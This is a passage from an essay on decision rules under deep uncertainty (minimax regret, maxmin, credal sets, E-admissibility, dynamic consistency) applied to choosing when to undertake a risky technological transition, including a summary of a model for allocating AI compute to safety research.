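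The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour in 1954. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) quotes his complaint that the rule may select the third of four strategies but switch to the second when the fourth becomes unavailable. Chernoff thought an undesirable strategy shouldn't affect the choice among the others. His objection rests on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, an axiom under which anyone who rejects an option shouldn't choose it after more options are added. The planner violates this axiom because she rejects a delay of 33 years when the maximum is 40 but chooses it when longer delays are allowed.

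The menu affects regret only through the best available option in each world, so an option that is never best makes no difference. If the law banned every delay above 40 years except 118, the answer would still be 33. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this weaker condition, the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, as one of its axioms for a form of minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this condition rules out the decoy effect, in which a seller makes one product more attractive by showing a clearly worse one beside it.

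### Is menu dependence a mistake?

Savage accepted Chernoff's criticism in part. He compared someone who follows the rule to a customer who is about to buy a chicken or a ham, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck. Nobody who behaves like this can claim to be choosing the best option. But Savage had offered the rule only as a rough guide for people whose probabilities are too vague to use.

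He also thought the pattern was natural for a group. A banquet committee might agree on chicken, learn that goose is available, and compromise on duck. The test worlds could stand for factions with different beliefs. Those who believe in World 1 want to wait 118 years, and a date of 33 years limits how much any faction thinks society is giving up. If a 118-year wait is impossible, that faction has less to complain about, and the compromise moves towards the dates the other factions prefer. This is a reasonable account of bargaining, though a faction could gain by getting extreme options onto the agenda.

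Manski defends minimax regret more directly, arguing that a decision maker wants to do well in the choice she actually faces, so it doesn't matter what she would have done with different options. Chernoff reported his own intuition and never showed that violating the axiom makes anyone worse off. Manski thinks the only rule everyone should accept when the probabilities are unknown is to avoid an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the test worlds, that rules out only delays shorter than about 12 years or longer than about 118 years. He considers minimax regret one reasonable way to choose among the rest, but doesn't claim it is better than maxmin or expected utility.

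Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity in people's choices. On this view, the planner's shift from 33 years to 25 is a sign that she can't assign probabilities to the possible worlds. If she knew which world was real, removing options she didn't want would not change her choice.

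Maxmin avoids menu dependence but satisfies a weaker independence axiom than minimax regret does for a given menu. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that Stoye's axioms for minimax regret keep the full independence axiom for a given menu, while maxmin satisfies only the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that a single preference ordering can represent maxmin, whereas regret needs a separate choice for each menu.

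Maxmin can change the planner's choice of date because of something she can't affect. Suppose only Worlds 1 and 4 are possible, so both rules recommend waiting about 33 years. The planner then learns that a fair coin will decide whether she stays in charge, and that her replacement would wait 118 years. Every regret is halved, because she can't affect what her replacement does, and the least regretted date is still about 33 years. Under maxmin, however, she now plans to cross after 12 years. Her replacement's delay would be so harmful in World 4 that World 4 is the worst case whatever she chooses, so she picks the date that is best there.

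A maxmin planner could defend this as hedging against her replacement. Someone who finds it strange has a reason to prefer minimax regret, but she must then accept that her choice can depend on which other options are listed. Neither axiom seems compelling enough to decide between the two rules.

### Which delays belong on the menu?

Manski's reply works best when the decision maker knows her options. A farmer knows which crops he can plant, but a society may not know how long it can delay a transition. Rivals might go first, or a later government might abandon the plan. If a delay of more than 40 years is impossible, it shouldn't be listed as an option, and the planner has no reason to regret not choosing it. She should then make the transition after about 25 years.

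If she only suspects that long delays are impossible, she can keep them among the options and add versions of the test worlds in which a rival makes the transition in year 40 unless she already has, at whatever transition risk remains by then. Her regrets in the original four worlds are at least as large as in the added versions, so the least-regretted delay goes back to 33 years. That is eight years longer than if she knew long delays were impossible, even though delays of 25 and 33 years are both possible in every world.

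If a rival might act at any time, the danger belongs in the background hazard, and the list of options can stay the same. If a reckless rival adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard in all four test worlds, the least regretted date falls from 33 years to about 8. Treating such a rival as a 40-year deadline would therefore lead to far too long a wait.

Before calculating any regrets, the planner should also list her options. A group that wants an early transition could persuade her to remove long delays from the list as politically unrealistic, and a group that wants a late one could do the same with short delays. Either change would move her date without changing her evidence about the hazard or safety progress.

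### Hopeless worlds and extreme ones

The hopeless model doesn't affect the least regretted date, because every date has zero regret there. The nearly hopeless fifth world, with safety progress of 0.0001, doesn't affect it either, although it led a maxmin planner to wait 100 years. Even the best date in that world gives a chance of success below 0.4 percent, so no date's regret there can exceed that, and the least regretted wait is still 33 years.

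If the years before the transition have value, crossing in the hopeless model causes some regret because it cuts those years short. Suppose a successful transition leads to a future worth 2,000 years of present life, and the hazard in the hopeless model is 0.01. The maxmin choice is then never to cross, but the least regretted wait is about 38 years.

Puppe and Schlag (2007) suggest another way to avoid the problem. They revisit John Milnor's 1954 axioms and find that these support maxmin only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap, and that minimax regret also depends on such overlap. If the payoffs in one state are always lower than those in every other state, the axioms allow that state to be ignored, so a planner could leave out the completely hopeless model.

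An extreme model can still change the least regretted date if the date matters in that model. Suppose the fifth world has a hazard of 10 percent a year and fast safety progress. A 33-year wait would almost certainly end in disaster there, while crossing after two years would succeed with probability 0.54. Adding this world moves the least regretted date from 33 years to 12. If the fifth world is instead ten times slower than World 1, with a hazard of 0.0001 and progress of 0.002, the date moves to 59 years. As with maxmin, these results don't depend on how unlikely the added worlds are.

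Savage used a bet to show the problem with ignoring likelihood. Someone offers you even odds on whether internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, you would choose a side by tossing a coin, although almost anyone in 1954 would have bet against obsolescence. Savage thought the rule was acceptable mainly when its largest regret was small compared with the losses that other serious options risked, which he expected when observations were easy to make. A regret of 13 percentage points in humanity's chance of success is hard to call small, and society can't easily observe the background hazard. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

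### Proportional regret and random dates

So far regret has been a difference between two probabilities. A planner could instead use their ratio and minimise the largest percentage by which her chance of success falls short of the best available. In the four test worlds this gives the same date, because Worlds 1 and 4 determine the date and the best chance of success is the same in both.

Including the nearly hopeless fifth world makes the choice between the two measures matter. Waiting 33 years there gives a 0.24 percent chance of success, compared with a best possible 0.37 percent. The difference is negligible, but the proportional shortfall is 35 percent. Minimising proportional regret moves the date to about 43 years, and it stays there however slow progress becomes, though the ratio is undefined if progress is exactly zero. Absolute regret seems more sensible for a planner who cares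 about the probability of success itself, since even a large proportional shortfall in a tiny chance barely changes that probability.

Savage also allowed *mixed acts*, in which the decision maker chooses at random, for example by tossing a coin. A Bayesian gains nothing from mixing, because the average of several expected values can't exceed the highest of them. But mixing can reduce the largest expected regret. Suppose only two worlds are possible, World 1 and the one with a 10 percent yearly hazard and fast progress. The least regretted fixed date is 12 years, with a largest regret of 0.25. A lottery with a 64 percent chance of crossing after 3 years and a 36 percent chance of crossing after 118 years lowers the largest expected regret to 0.20.

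In the four test worlds, no lottery does better than a fixed wait of 33 years. This is fortunate, because a lottery would be hard to justify to the public, and any advantage it had would exist only before the draw. If the lottery selects 118 years and the hazard turns out to be 10 percent, the regret is 0.54, and a government that can draw again will be tempted to do so.

### Choosing a safety budget before knowing what works

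Gan applies minimax regret to AI in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The scenario is again 18 months long, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. At that speed, a company devotes 50 percent of its computing power to research on stronger AI, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator wants to lower the chance of catastrophe within the same 12-month limit on delays, but customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

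The regulator must fix the shares for the whole period before she knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible safety technologies, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing computing power, whether it also speeds up capability research (which he calls spillover), and whether danger continues after the strongest model arrives. For each technology, he finds the constant shares that a regulator who knew the technology would choose. He then looks for the set of shares with the smallest worst-case regret, in percentage points of catastrophe risk, among those that meet both limits under every technology.

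In Gan's main case, *full redeployment*, customers can immediately use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs once the strongest model is finished. The chosen rule leaves capability research at 50 percent and raises safety research to 14.5 percent by reducing the customers' share. Its worst regret is 5.90 points, under one of the technologies with spillover. In the ten technologies without spillover, regret never exceeds 0.28 points for any of the budgets he tries, and at the 11.5 percent budget it never exceeds 0.15 points.

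Regret is small in those ten technologies because the best choice is nearly the same for all of them. Without spillover, a rule's cost to customers doesn't depend on how well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which rules cost too much. The ranking of the remaining rules also hardly changes. Likewise, the best dates in Worlds 2 and 3 are only three years apart. If these were the only possible worlds, a planner could choose a date with a regret below 0.1 percentage points without knowing which was real.

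With spillover, extra safety research also advances capability, so it causes less delay and costs customers less. An informed regulator would use the savings to increase safety, but a rule fixed in advance has to be affordable even if there is no spillover. Learning whether spillover exists would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90. This comparison assumes the regulator can learn either answer with certainty and for free.

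A rule can have low regret and still be very risky. Under one technology in which danger continues after the strongest model arrives, the chosen rule has zero regret because no other rule on the list does better, yet its chance of catastrophe is 99.25 percent. Gan also warns that differences in probability shrink when catastrophe is nearly certain, so the rules could rank differently if regret were measured in cumulative hazard, which amounts to using proportional regret. Under a technology that combines weak productivity, partly outdated results and spillover, the regret is only 0.24 percentage points, but the chance of survival is 1.94 percent instead of 2.18 percent. That is a loss of 11 percent, close to the 12 percent loss in the baseline technology with spillover.

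These regrets also depend on which rules are compared. Gan compares 11,804 rules, with shares that change in steps of half a percentage point, and the informed regulator has to choose from the same grid. In the baseline technology, the chosen rule has zero regret and a risk of 58.05 percent. A safety share of 14.77 percent, which lies between two grid points, would lower the risk to 57.68 percent. If shares between grid points are allowed, the regret is therefore at least 0.37 points even among constant rules, which exceeds the limit of 0.28 points on the grid.

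Rules that change over time make a much larger difference. If the company does most of its safety research early, the risk in the baseline technology falls to 51.01 percent within the same budget, about seven percentage points below the risk under the chosen rule. Gan's bound shows that a regulator limited to constant shares loses little by not knowing how productive safety research is, but it doesn't justify that limit.

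## If beliefs are sets of probabilities, which delays are permissible?

Maxmin and minimax regret usually pick out a single date, even for a planner who has no basis for weighting the test worlds. She could instead accept that her evidence leaves many dates open and ask only which ones it rules out. She would then represent her beliefs by a *credal set*, a collection of probability functions that are all compatible with her evidence. One function might give World 1 a probability of 0.1 and another 0.7. Her credence in World 1 is then the whole range between them, and no number in that range represents her belief better than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The planner believes whatever the members all agree on and has no settled view where they differ.

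### Why evidence might call for a set

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You have no relevant statistics and the situation has no obvious symmetry, so 54 percent confidence that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better supported than 18 or 91 percent.

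Elga thinks a rational person must still have a precise probability, but he quotes several philosophers who disagree. James Joyce holds that imprecise beliefs are the proper response to unspecific evidence, however good we are at reasoning. Isaac Levi thinks that someone who has considered the evidence calmly may conclude that any definite number would be arbitrary. Peter Walley considers lack of information the most important source of imprecision.

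Joyce's argument relies on a distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be biased. The evidence is balanced in both cases, so a Bayesian might give each coin a one-half probability of landing heads, but there is much more evidence about the first. A credal set can represent this difference by giving heads a probability of one half for the first coin and a range from zero to one for the second.

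A Bayesian can reply that her probabilities already reflect the difference, because one more toss would hardly change her opinion of the first coin but could greatly change her opinion of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't justify preferring to bet on the first coin. That is true, but it isn't a problem for a Bayesian who sees no reason for the preference.

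An ambiguity set used for caution need not describe anyone's beliefs. A regulator who is nearly certain of World 2 might still test her plans against World 3, as an engineer might test a bridge against a load she never expects. The standard for a credal set is stricter, because it can include a function that gives World 3 a probability of one only if the planner thinks her evidence is compatible with being certain of World 3. Elga notes that Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin theory doesn't require perfectly rational people to have imprecise beliefs, so someone who accepts his argument could still use maxmin as a practical rule.

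### Three tests

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several ways to choose with a credal set. Three of them can leave more than one option permissible:

- *E-admissibility*, which Levi advocated, permits an option if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected value.
- *Maximality*, which Walley advocated, permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every function.
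- *Interval dominance* permits an option unless its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.

E-admissibility is the strictest of the three rules and interval dominance is the most lenient. If an option is best under some probability function in the set, no alternative can beat it under all of them, so every E-admissible option is maximal. If one option's lowest expected value is above another's highest, the first beats the second under every function, so every maximal option also passes interval dominance.

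In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70, and you may choose one of six bets.

| Bet | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Expected value | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | all three tests |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | all three tests |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | all three tests |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
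| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality and interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance only |

Bet 4 fails every test because even its highest expected value is below the guaranteed 2.35 of bet 5. Bet 6 isn't maximal because bet 1 has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Bet 5 is the maxmin choice, but it isn't the best bet at any single probability. Bet 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 1 when that probability is above 2/3, and bet 3 in between.

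### Applying the tests to the four worlds

Suppose the planner's credal set contains every possible way of dividing the probability among the four test worlds.

| Date (years from now) | Lowest and highest success probability | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.50 | none |
| 5 | 0.52 to 0.81 | interval dominance only |
| 12 | 0.54 to 0.94 | all three tests |
| 20 | 0.54 to 0.97 | all three tests |
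| 60 | 0.47 to 0.94 | all three tests |
| 118 | 0.29 to 0.89 | all three tests |
| 200 | 0.13 to 0.82 | interval dominance only |
| 700 | 0.00 to 0.50 | none |

E-admissibility and maximality both permit every delay from about 12 to about 118 years, the same range that Manski's minimal rule left open. Throughout this period, waiting is better in World 1 and crossing is better in World 4, so each delay in the range is best under some weighting of the two worlds.

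Interval dominance permits any delay from about six months to about 600 years, which is too wide a range to be useful. It doesn't account for our being in the same world whether we wait 5 years or 12, even if we don't know which world that is. It still excludes an immediate launch, because a 20-year wait guarantees a 0.54 chance of success and launching today offers only 0.50.

Levi thought credal sets should include every mixture of their members. Without mixtures, the planner would have only four probability functions, each giving one world probability 1, and the E-admissible delays would be 12, 20, 23 and 118 years. The maximal delays would stay the same, since a delay that beats another in every world also beats it under every mixture.

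Gaps can appear even with mixtures if the models are far apart. Suppose the only possible worlds are World 1 and the earlier example with a 10 percent yearly hazard and fast safety progress. Every wait between 2 and 118 years is maximal, because a longer wait helps in World 1 and hurts in the other world. But only waits of about 2 to 3 years or about 118 years are E-admissible. A 12-year wait succeeds with probability 0.60 in World 1 and 0.29 in the other world. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of crossing after 3 years and a 40 percent chance of crossing after 118 does better in both, with probabilities of 0.66 and 0.32. The gap would close if the planner also admitted the models in between, because the best wait would then change gradually from one model to the next.

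Troffaes sees this as a possible advantage of E-admissibility, because no lottery can beat an E-admissible option under every probability function in the set. In his coin example, a lottery between bets 2 and 3 guarantees an expected value of 2.4, slightly more than bet 5. But a society is unlikely to choose its date by lottery. If it won't use one, the 12-year wait is a reasonable compromise, and maximality permits it.

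Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, also leans towards maximality. He objects that E-admissibility can't be reduced to comparisons between pairs of options. In the last example, a 12-year wait is E-admissible if the only alternative is 3 years or if the only alternative is 118, but not if both are available. He also argues that E-admissibility conflicts with the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour problem, because no single probability function supports both. This second objection seems weaker, because each of Ellsberg's choices is between two bets. E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options, so E-admissibility permits each choice taken separately.

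Under either rule, better evidence narrows the range of permissible delays. If the planner's evidence requires her to give every test world a probability of at least 10 percent, the permissible delays run from about 13 to 75 years. At 20 percent they run from about 16 to 30 years, and at 25 percent only the equal-weight delay of 20 years remains. But ruling out an immediate launch depends on assuming a starting risk of one half. In the broader set drawn from published estimates, which allows a starting risk as low as 5 percent, an immediate launch is permissible.

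Chernoff's objection to minimax regret doesn't apply to either rule. If the law forbids delays of more than 40 years, the permissible delays in the test worlds are those from 12 to 40 years. Any remaining delay that no alternative could exclude before the ban is still permissible after it, because the ban only removes alternatives.

### Choosing among permissible dates

When many delays are permissible, the planner could pick any of them, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the chance of success, such as cost or public support. This seems harmless when the permissible delays run from 16 to 30 years, but less so when they run from 12 to 118 years, since the choice between 12 and 118 could change the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

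A second criterion would narrow the choice. In Elga's account of Levi's rule, a rational option must be E-admissible and meet further conditions that depend on the person's values. One possible condition is a *security rule*, which compares the worst outcomes of the remaining options. In the coin example, E-admissibility first removes bet 5, which maxmin would have chosen, and the security rule then favors bet 3, whose worst payoff is 2.

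For the transition, the result depends on what security means. If it means the worst possible outcome, all dates tie, because catastrophe is possible at any of them. If it means the lowest chance of success, the planner waits 20 years, as under maxmin. She could equally use minimax regret as her second criterion and wait 33 years. Both dates are permissible, so the two rules again give different dates, but neither can now lead her to a date that her evidence excludes.

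A decision-maker might prefer to suspend judgement about the date of the transition. For the first 12 years, this doesn't conflict with any permissible plan, because every permissible plan in the test worlds involves waiting at least that long. A government could fund safety research today, for example, without deciding whether to wait 20 years or 100. After year 12 it can still suspend judgement, but each year it must either make the transition or wait.

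### Why a small improvement may not settle the choice

Two permissible dates need not be equally good. If a planner thinks two options are exactly equal, a slight improvement to either should lead her to choose it. But if she has no settled preference between them, a small improvement to one may leave her just as undecided, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Crossing after 12 years has a 0.60 chance of success in World 1 and 0.85 in World 4, while crossing after 118 years has a 0.85 chance in World 1 and 0.31 in World 4. If a new monitoring system added one percentage point to the 12-year plan's chance of success in every world, the improved plan would clearly be better than the original. It still wouldn't beat waiting 118 years, because its chance of success in World 1 would be 0.61, compared with 0.85 for the longer wait. To beat the longer wait under every probability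 function, the 12-year plan would need an improvement of about 25 points. If society could also choose any other date, the one-point improvement would rule out only waits of between about 12 and 13 years.

A series of permissible choices can therefore leave the planner worse off. Suppose she starts with the improved 12-year plan and switches to the 118-year plan, which is permissible because neither beats the other. The monitoring system then loses its funding, and she switches from the 118-year plan to the original 12-year one. Each switch was permissible when she made it, but she ends up with a plan that is worse than her first in every world.

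### Elga's two bets

Elga uses a simpler sequence to argue that imprecise beliefs are irrational. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow is the range from 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know about both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. A person with a precise probability and no aversion to risk would always accept at least one, since A is favorable when rain is less than 60 percent likely and B when it is more than 40 percent likely. Your expected value for A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and for B from −$7.50 to $10. Under E-admissibility or maximality, you may decline A, and then you may decline B. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would decline both, since that means giving up a certain $5.

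He considers several ways to avoid this result:

- You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent. But if evidence can justify such precise betting, Elga sees no remaining reason to object to precise beliefs.
- Declining A could narrow your range so that you then accept B. Elga objects that you would become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather, much as if wearing a raincoat made you expect rain.
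- Declining A could commit you to a plan to accept B, or the sequence could be irrational even though each choice in it is permissible. Elga replies that B pays the same whether or not anyone offered you A. If you care only about money, the earlier offer shouldn't affect what you may do now.

Levi accepts that a rational person may decline both bets. He sees no reason why two separate decisions should both be best under the same probability function, and thinks requiring this would make our opinions too rigid over time.

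Other critics point out that maxmin avoids the problem if you think ahead. Once you have accepted A, you would accept B too, because adding B guarantees $5 while declining it leaves a worst expected value of −$5. If you decline A, you would also decline B and gain nothing. Knowing this, you accept A. Elga had claimed that a rule of this kind permits declining both bets, and he corrects the mistake in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

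In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule may legitimately permit declining both bets. They also note that an argument like Elga's would show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong.

Elga's case has an analogue in the timing decision. Suppose one reform raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points in World 1 and lowers it by 10 in World 4, while a second lowers it by 10 in World 1 and raises it by 15 in World 4. Together they add five points in either world. A planner who considers them together can't permissibly reject both, but two governments that consider them separately might each reject one. This is a good reason to compare complete plans where possible. It seems a weaker reason to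 adopt a precise prior, because consistency alone doesn't justify one.

### Cluelessness about the long run

Mogensen applies maximality to charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on the average wish it grants a critically ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for roughly $4,500. Mogensen argues that an impartial donor may have no reason to prefer donating to the malaria charity, even though doing so seems clearly better.

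Mogensen's argument starts from the claim that most of the difference in value between two actions comes from their effects on the distant future. Mosquito nets might increase the population, or decrease it if parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children. Estimates of this response differ between studies, and a larger population could be good or bad. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If we can't tell from the evidence whether the nets raise or lower the risk by such tiny amounts, the wish will have a higher expected value than the nets under some functions in a reasonable credal set. Maximality then permits either donation. Mogensen suspects that the same is true of projects meant to reduce extinction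 risk, because we have little evidence that they work.

In the timing model, the chance of success measures a date's value only if every successful transition is equally good. Suppose the credal set includes a function under which each year of delay makes the outcome 1 percent less valuable, perhaps because institutions decay. In World 3, this has the same effect as doubling the hazard to 0.02, so the planner may cross today. Suppose another function makes the outcome 0.1 percent more valuable for each year of delay. In World 1, this gain cancels the hazard, and as long as the gain continues, a longer wait is always better. With both functions in the set, every date is permissible, even though the effects are too small to measure.

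One response is to insist on precise probabilities. A forum post that shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses a related argument for cluelessness on this ground. *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that the arguments for precise beliefs fail, and that indeterminate beliefs could leave us unable to call most interventions good for the distant future. A planner with precise probabilities would always have an answer, but here it would depend on her guesses about whether delay improves the outcome by a tenth of a percent a year.

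Another response is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. This works if the planner has no reason to expect delay to help rather than harm the outcome. It is less convincing when she has several reasons on each side and can't tell which are stronger, as with the effects of population growth.

A stricter decision rule, E-admissibility, might also help. Mogensen notes that if a function ranks the nets below the wish because of harmful population growth, it may rank family planning above both. Under E-admissibility, the wish would then be impermissible as long as every function ranked some alternative above it, even if the alternative differed from function to function. He isn't sure that suitable alternatives exist. This response also doesn't help much with timing, because each date may rank highest under some function.

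Mogensen admits that he can't prove our credences must be so spread out, and that philosophers lack a good theory of how evidence should determine a credal set. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities are best. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* argues that he understates the uncertainty by leaving out alien civilisations and important considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Including these would widen the credal set further. A planner could keep the set smaller by admitting only effects for which she has some evidence, whether they favor waiting or crossing.

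### Is waiting the default?

If the evidence doesn't settle when to make the transition, it may seem natural to keep things as they are. Betting gives this idea some support, since a person with imprecise beliefs may decline both sides of a bet and keep exactly the money she had. Critics complain that imprecise beliefs lead to paralysis. Defenders answer that someone whose evidence doesn't rank two options shouldn't pretend that it does.

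Society has no equivalent of declining the bet, because it faces the background hazard while it waits. Waiting is already one of the options being compared, and the hazard's size differs across the probability functions.

Treating waiting as the default would also greatly change the crossing date. If the planner waits each year unless every function in the set favors crossing immediately, she crosses after about 118 years in the four test worlds. If she instead crosses unless every function favors waiting, she crosses after about 12 years. The first policy is disastrous in World 4, and the second does badly in World 1.

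The status quo isn't always clear, either. If companies will deploy a technology in 15 years unless someone stops them, the status quo is a 15-year wait. If the law forbids deployment for a century, it is a 100-year wait. A planner who departs from the status quo only when every probability function favors doing so would keep either arrangement. She would intervene if the companies planned to deploy in five years, because a 12-year wait is better in all four worlds.

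A society that waits can still cross later, but one that crosses cannot go back. This is a reason to wait if the society expects to learn something that could change its decision. If it will learn nothing, the option to cross later has no value beyond what the success probabilities for later dates already include.

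## Does the planned date survive the arrival of new evidence?

A society that waits learns something every year, even if only that no catastrophe has happened yet. A Bayesian planner can allow for this in advance. If she gives Worlds 1 and 4 equal weight and rules out the others, she plans to make the transition after 18 years, and she will still want to make it then if society survives that long. A maxmin planner may get a different date when she applies the same rule to the same models a few years later.

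### Two ways to update a set of models

The planner can update every model by Bayes' rule and then take the worst case over all of them, an approach that economists call full Bayesian updating. She never discards a model. In the test worlds, each model has a fixed hazard, so survival changes only one thing: the years that society has already survived no longer count as a danger. At year t, the chance of success from crossing at a later date T is:

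V(T | t) = exp(−h(T − t)) × (1 − p0 exp(−kT))

Alternatively, she can use the likelihood threshold described earlier and drop any model under which the evidence is less than c times as probable as under the best-fitting model. But survival is weak evidence that the hazard is low, because surviving 20 years is 84 percent as likely in World 4, where the hazard is high, as in World 1, where it is low. With c at one tenth, she would keep World 4 in her set for 256 years.

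### A date that keeps receding

Suppose only Worlds 1 and 4 are possible and the planner keeps both. At the start, she plans to cross after 33 years. The table shows what happens if she applies maxmin again in later years.

| Year of planning | Planned crossing year | Lowest success probability, given survival so far | Lowest success probability for that date, seen from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
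| 0 | 33 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 33 | 54 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 74 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 107 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 118 | 118 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

World 4 limits the wait at first, because a long delay there is dangerous. By year 20, society has survived 20 of those dangerous years, so crossing in year 45 means surviving only 25 more. The date at which the two worlds are equally bad therefore keeps moving later. A planner who always follows her latest plan doesn't cross until year 118, the best date for World 1. Her guaranteed chance of success, judged from the start, falls from 0.72 to 0.31.

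She can easily miss the problem because each time she replans, the figure she sees is higher than the last. The alpha-maxmin planner described earlier also changed her mind, but only by about six weeks, whereas this planner loses decades by changing hers.

### Which doubts make the planner change her mind

Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty*, study the general form of this problem. Their decision maker wants to act as late as possible but before an unknown time limit. For example, a start-up can improve its product by waiting, but a competitor may launch first. In each model, the value of acting at date T is the chance that time hasn't run out, multiplied by the expected payoff from acting then. V(T) has the same form, where exp(−hT) is the chance that time hasn't run out and the payoff is the chance of a safe crossing, 1 − p0 exp(−kT).

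Auster and Kellner prove that when the models disagree only about the time left, the decision maker acts as soon as acting is best under any one of them. For example, if the hazard is either 0.001 or 0.01 and everything else has its central value, the planner crosses after 21 years, the best date for the high hazard. This is also the date she planned at the start, because the same model has the higher hazard throughout.

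The planner may make the transition earlier than she intended if the model with the higher hazard changes over time. Suppose one adviser expects a yearly hazard of 0.01 for 15 years and 0.001 afterwards, while another expects 0.001 for 15 years and 0.02 afterwards. The planner initially chooses a date 22 years away, which guarantees a success probability of 0.75. At year 15, the first adviser's high-hazard period ends and the second's begins. Under the second adviser's model, it is then best to make the transition immediately, so she does. Judged from the start, a transition at year 15 guarantees a success probability of only 0.69.

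Disagreement about the payoff from acting can have the opposite effect. At any moment, the worst case for acting immediately is the model with the lowest current payoff, and the decision maker waits a little longer if waiting is better under that model. In the receding example, that model is World 1, where slow safety progress makes crossing at any date after today riskier than in World 4. A decision maker who doesn't foresee her own changes of mind keeps waiting until the best date under that model.

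Even a tiny disagreement between the models about the payoff is enough to change the planned date. The planner crosses after 21 years because the hazard might be 0.01. If the model with a hazard of 0.001 also has a starting risk of 50.1 percent instead of 50, and she keeps replanning, she waits about 55 years. Her guaranteed chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.57, although nothing important about her evidence has changed.

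The planned date doesn't change when one model has both the highest hazard and the lowest payoff. World 3 has both, so a planner who considers all four test worlds plans to cross after 20 years and still wants to cross when year 20 arrives.

Auster and Kellner also consider an investor who funds a start-up until it has a breakthrough and must decide when to give up. If the investor's models differ only in how soon a breakthrough is likely, the investor gives up as soon as that is the best choice under any one of them. Similarly, a society waiting for a single breakthrough in safety research might stop waiting once the search was no longer worthwhile under its most pessimistic model.

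### Crossing early to prevent a longer delay

A far-sighted planner knows that she will be tempted to keep postponing. She can choose the best consistent plan, which is the best plan that she will still be willing to carry out when the time comes. To find it, Auster and Kellner work backwards. In Worlds 1 and 4, the planner will certainly cross in year 118. The latest earlier moment at which she would rather cross immediately than wait until then is year 112. Given that she would cross in year 112, the latest earlier moment at which she would rather cross than wait is year 106. Repeating this step gives years 99, 90, 79, 65 and finally 38, where the sequence ends.

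She therefore crosses in year 38, with a guaranteed success probability of 0.69. At that point she would prefer to wait until year 57, but she knows that she wouldn't cross in year 57 if she got there. The next year she would cross is 65, and waiting that long is too dangerous because of World 4. She also doesn't cross in year 33, as she originally planned, because when that year arrives she prefers to wait five more years.

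This is a reasonable response to a predictable weakness, but the date depends on small details. If the hazard in World 4 is 1.08 percent instead of 1 percent, the sequence ends at year 56. At 1.1 percent it has one more step, and she crosses in year 28. The date she would choose if she could bind herself moves only from 33 years to 31. Auster and Kellner prove that the far-sighted plan is stable when the payoff from acting is nearly the same across the models, but it differs greatly between Worlds 1 and 4.

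Dropping models that fit badly doesn't solve the problem either. Once the planner discards World 4, she would wait until year 118. A far-sighted planner foresees this and crosses while she still takes World 4 seriously. With c at 0.75, she would discard it after 32 years, so she crosses in year 32. With c at 0.9, she would discard it after 12 years, so she crosses in year 12 and guarantees a success probability of only 0.60. The rule was supposed to help her learn from survival, but it leads her to act before she can learn much. A planner who doesn't foresee her changes of mind still waits until year 118, whatever the threshold.

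### Adding models to make the plan stable

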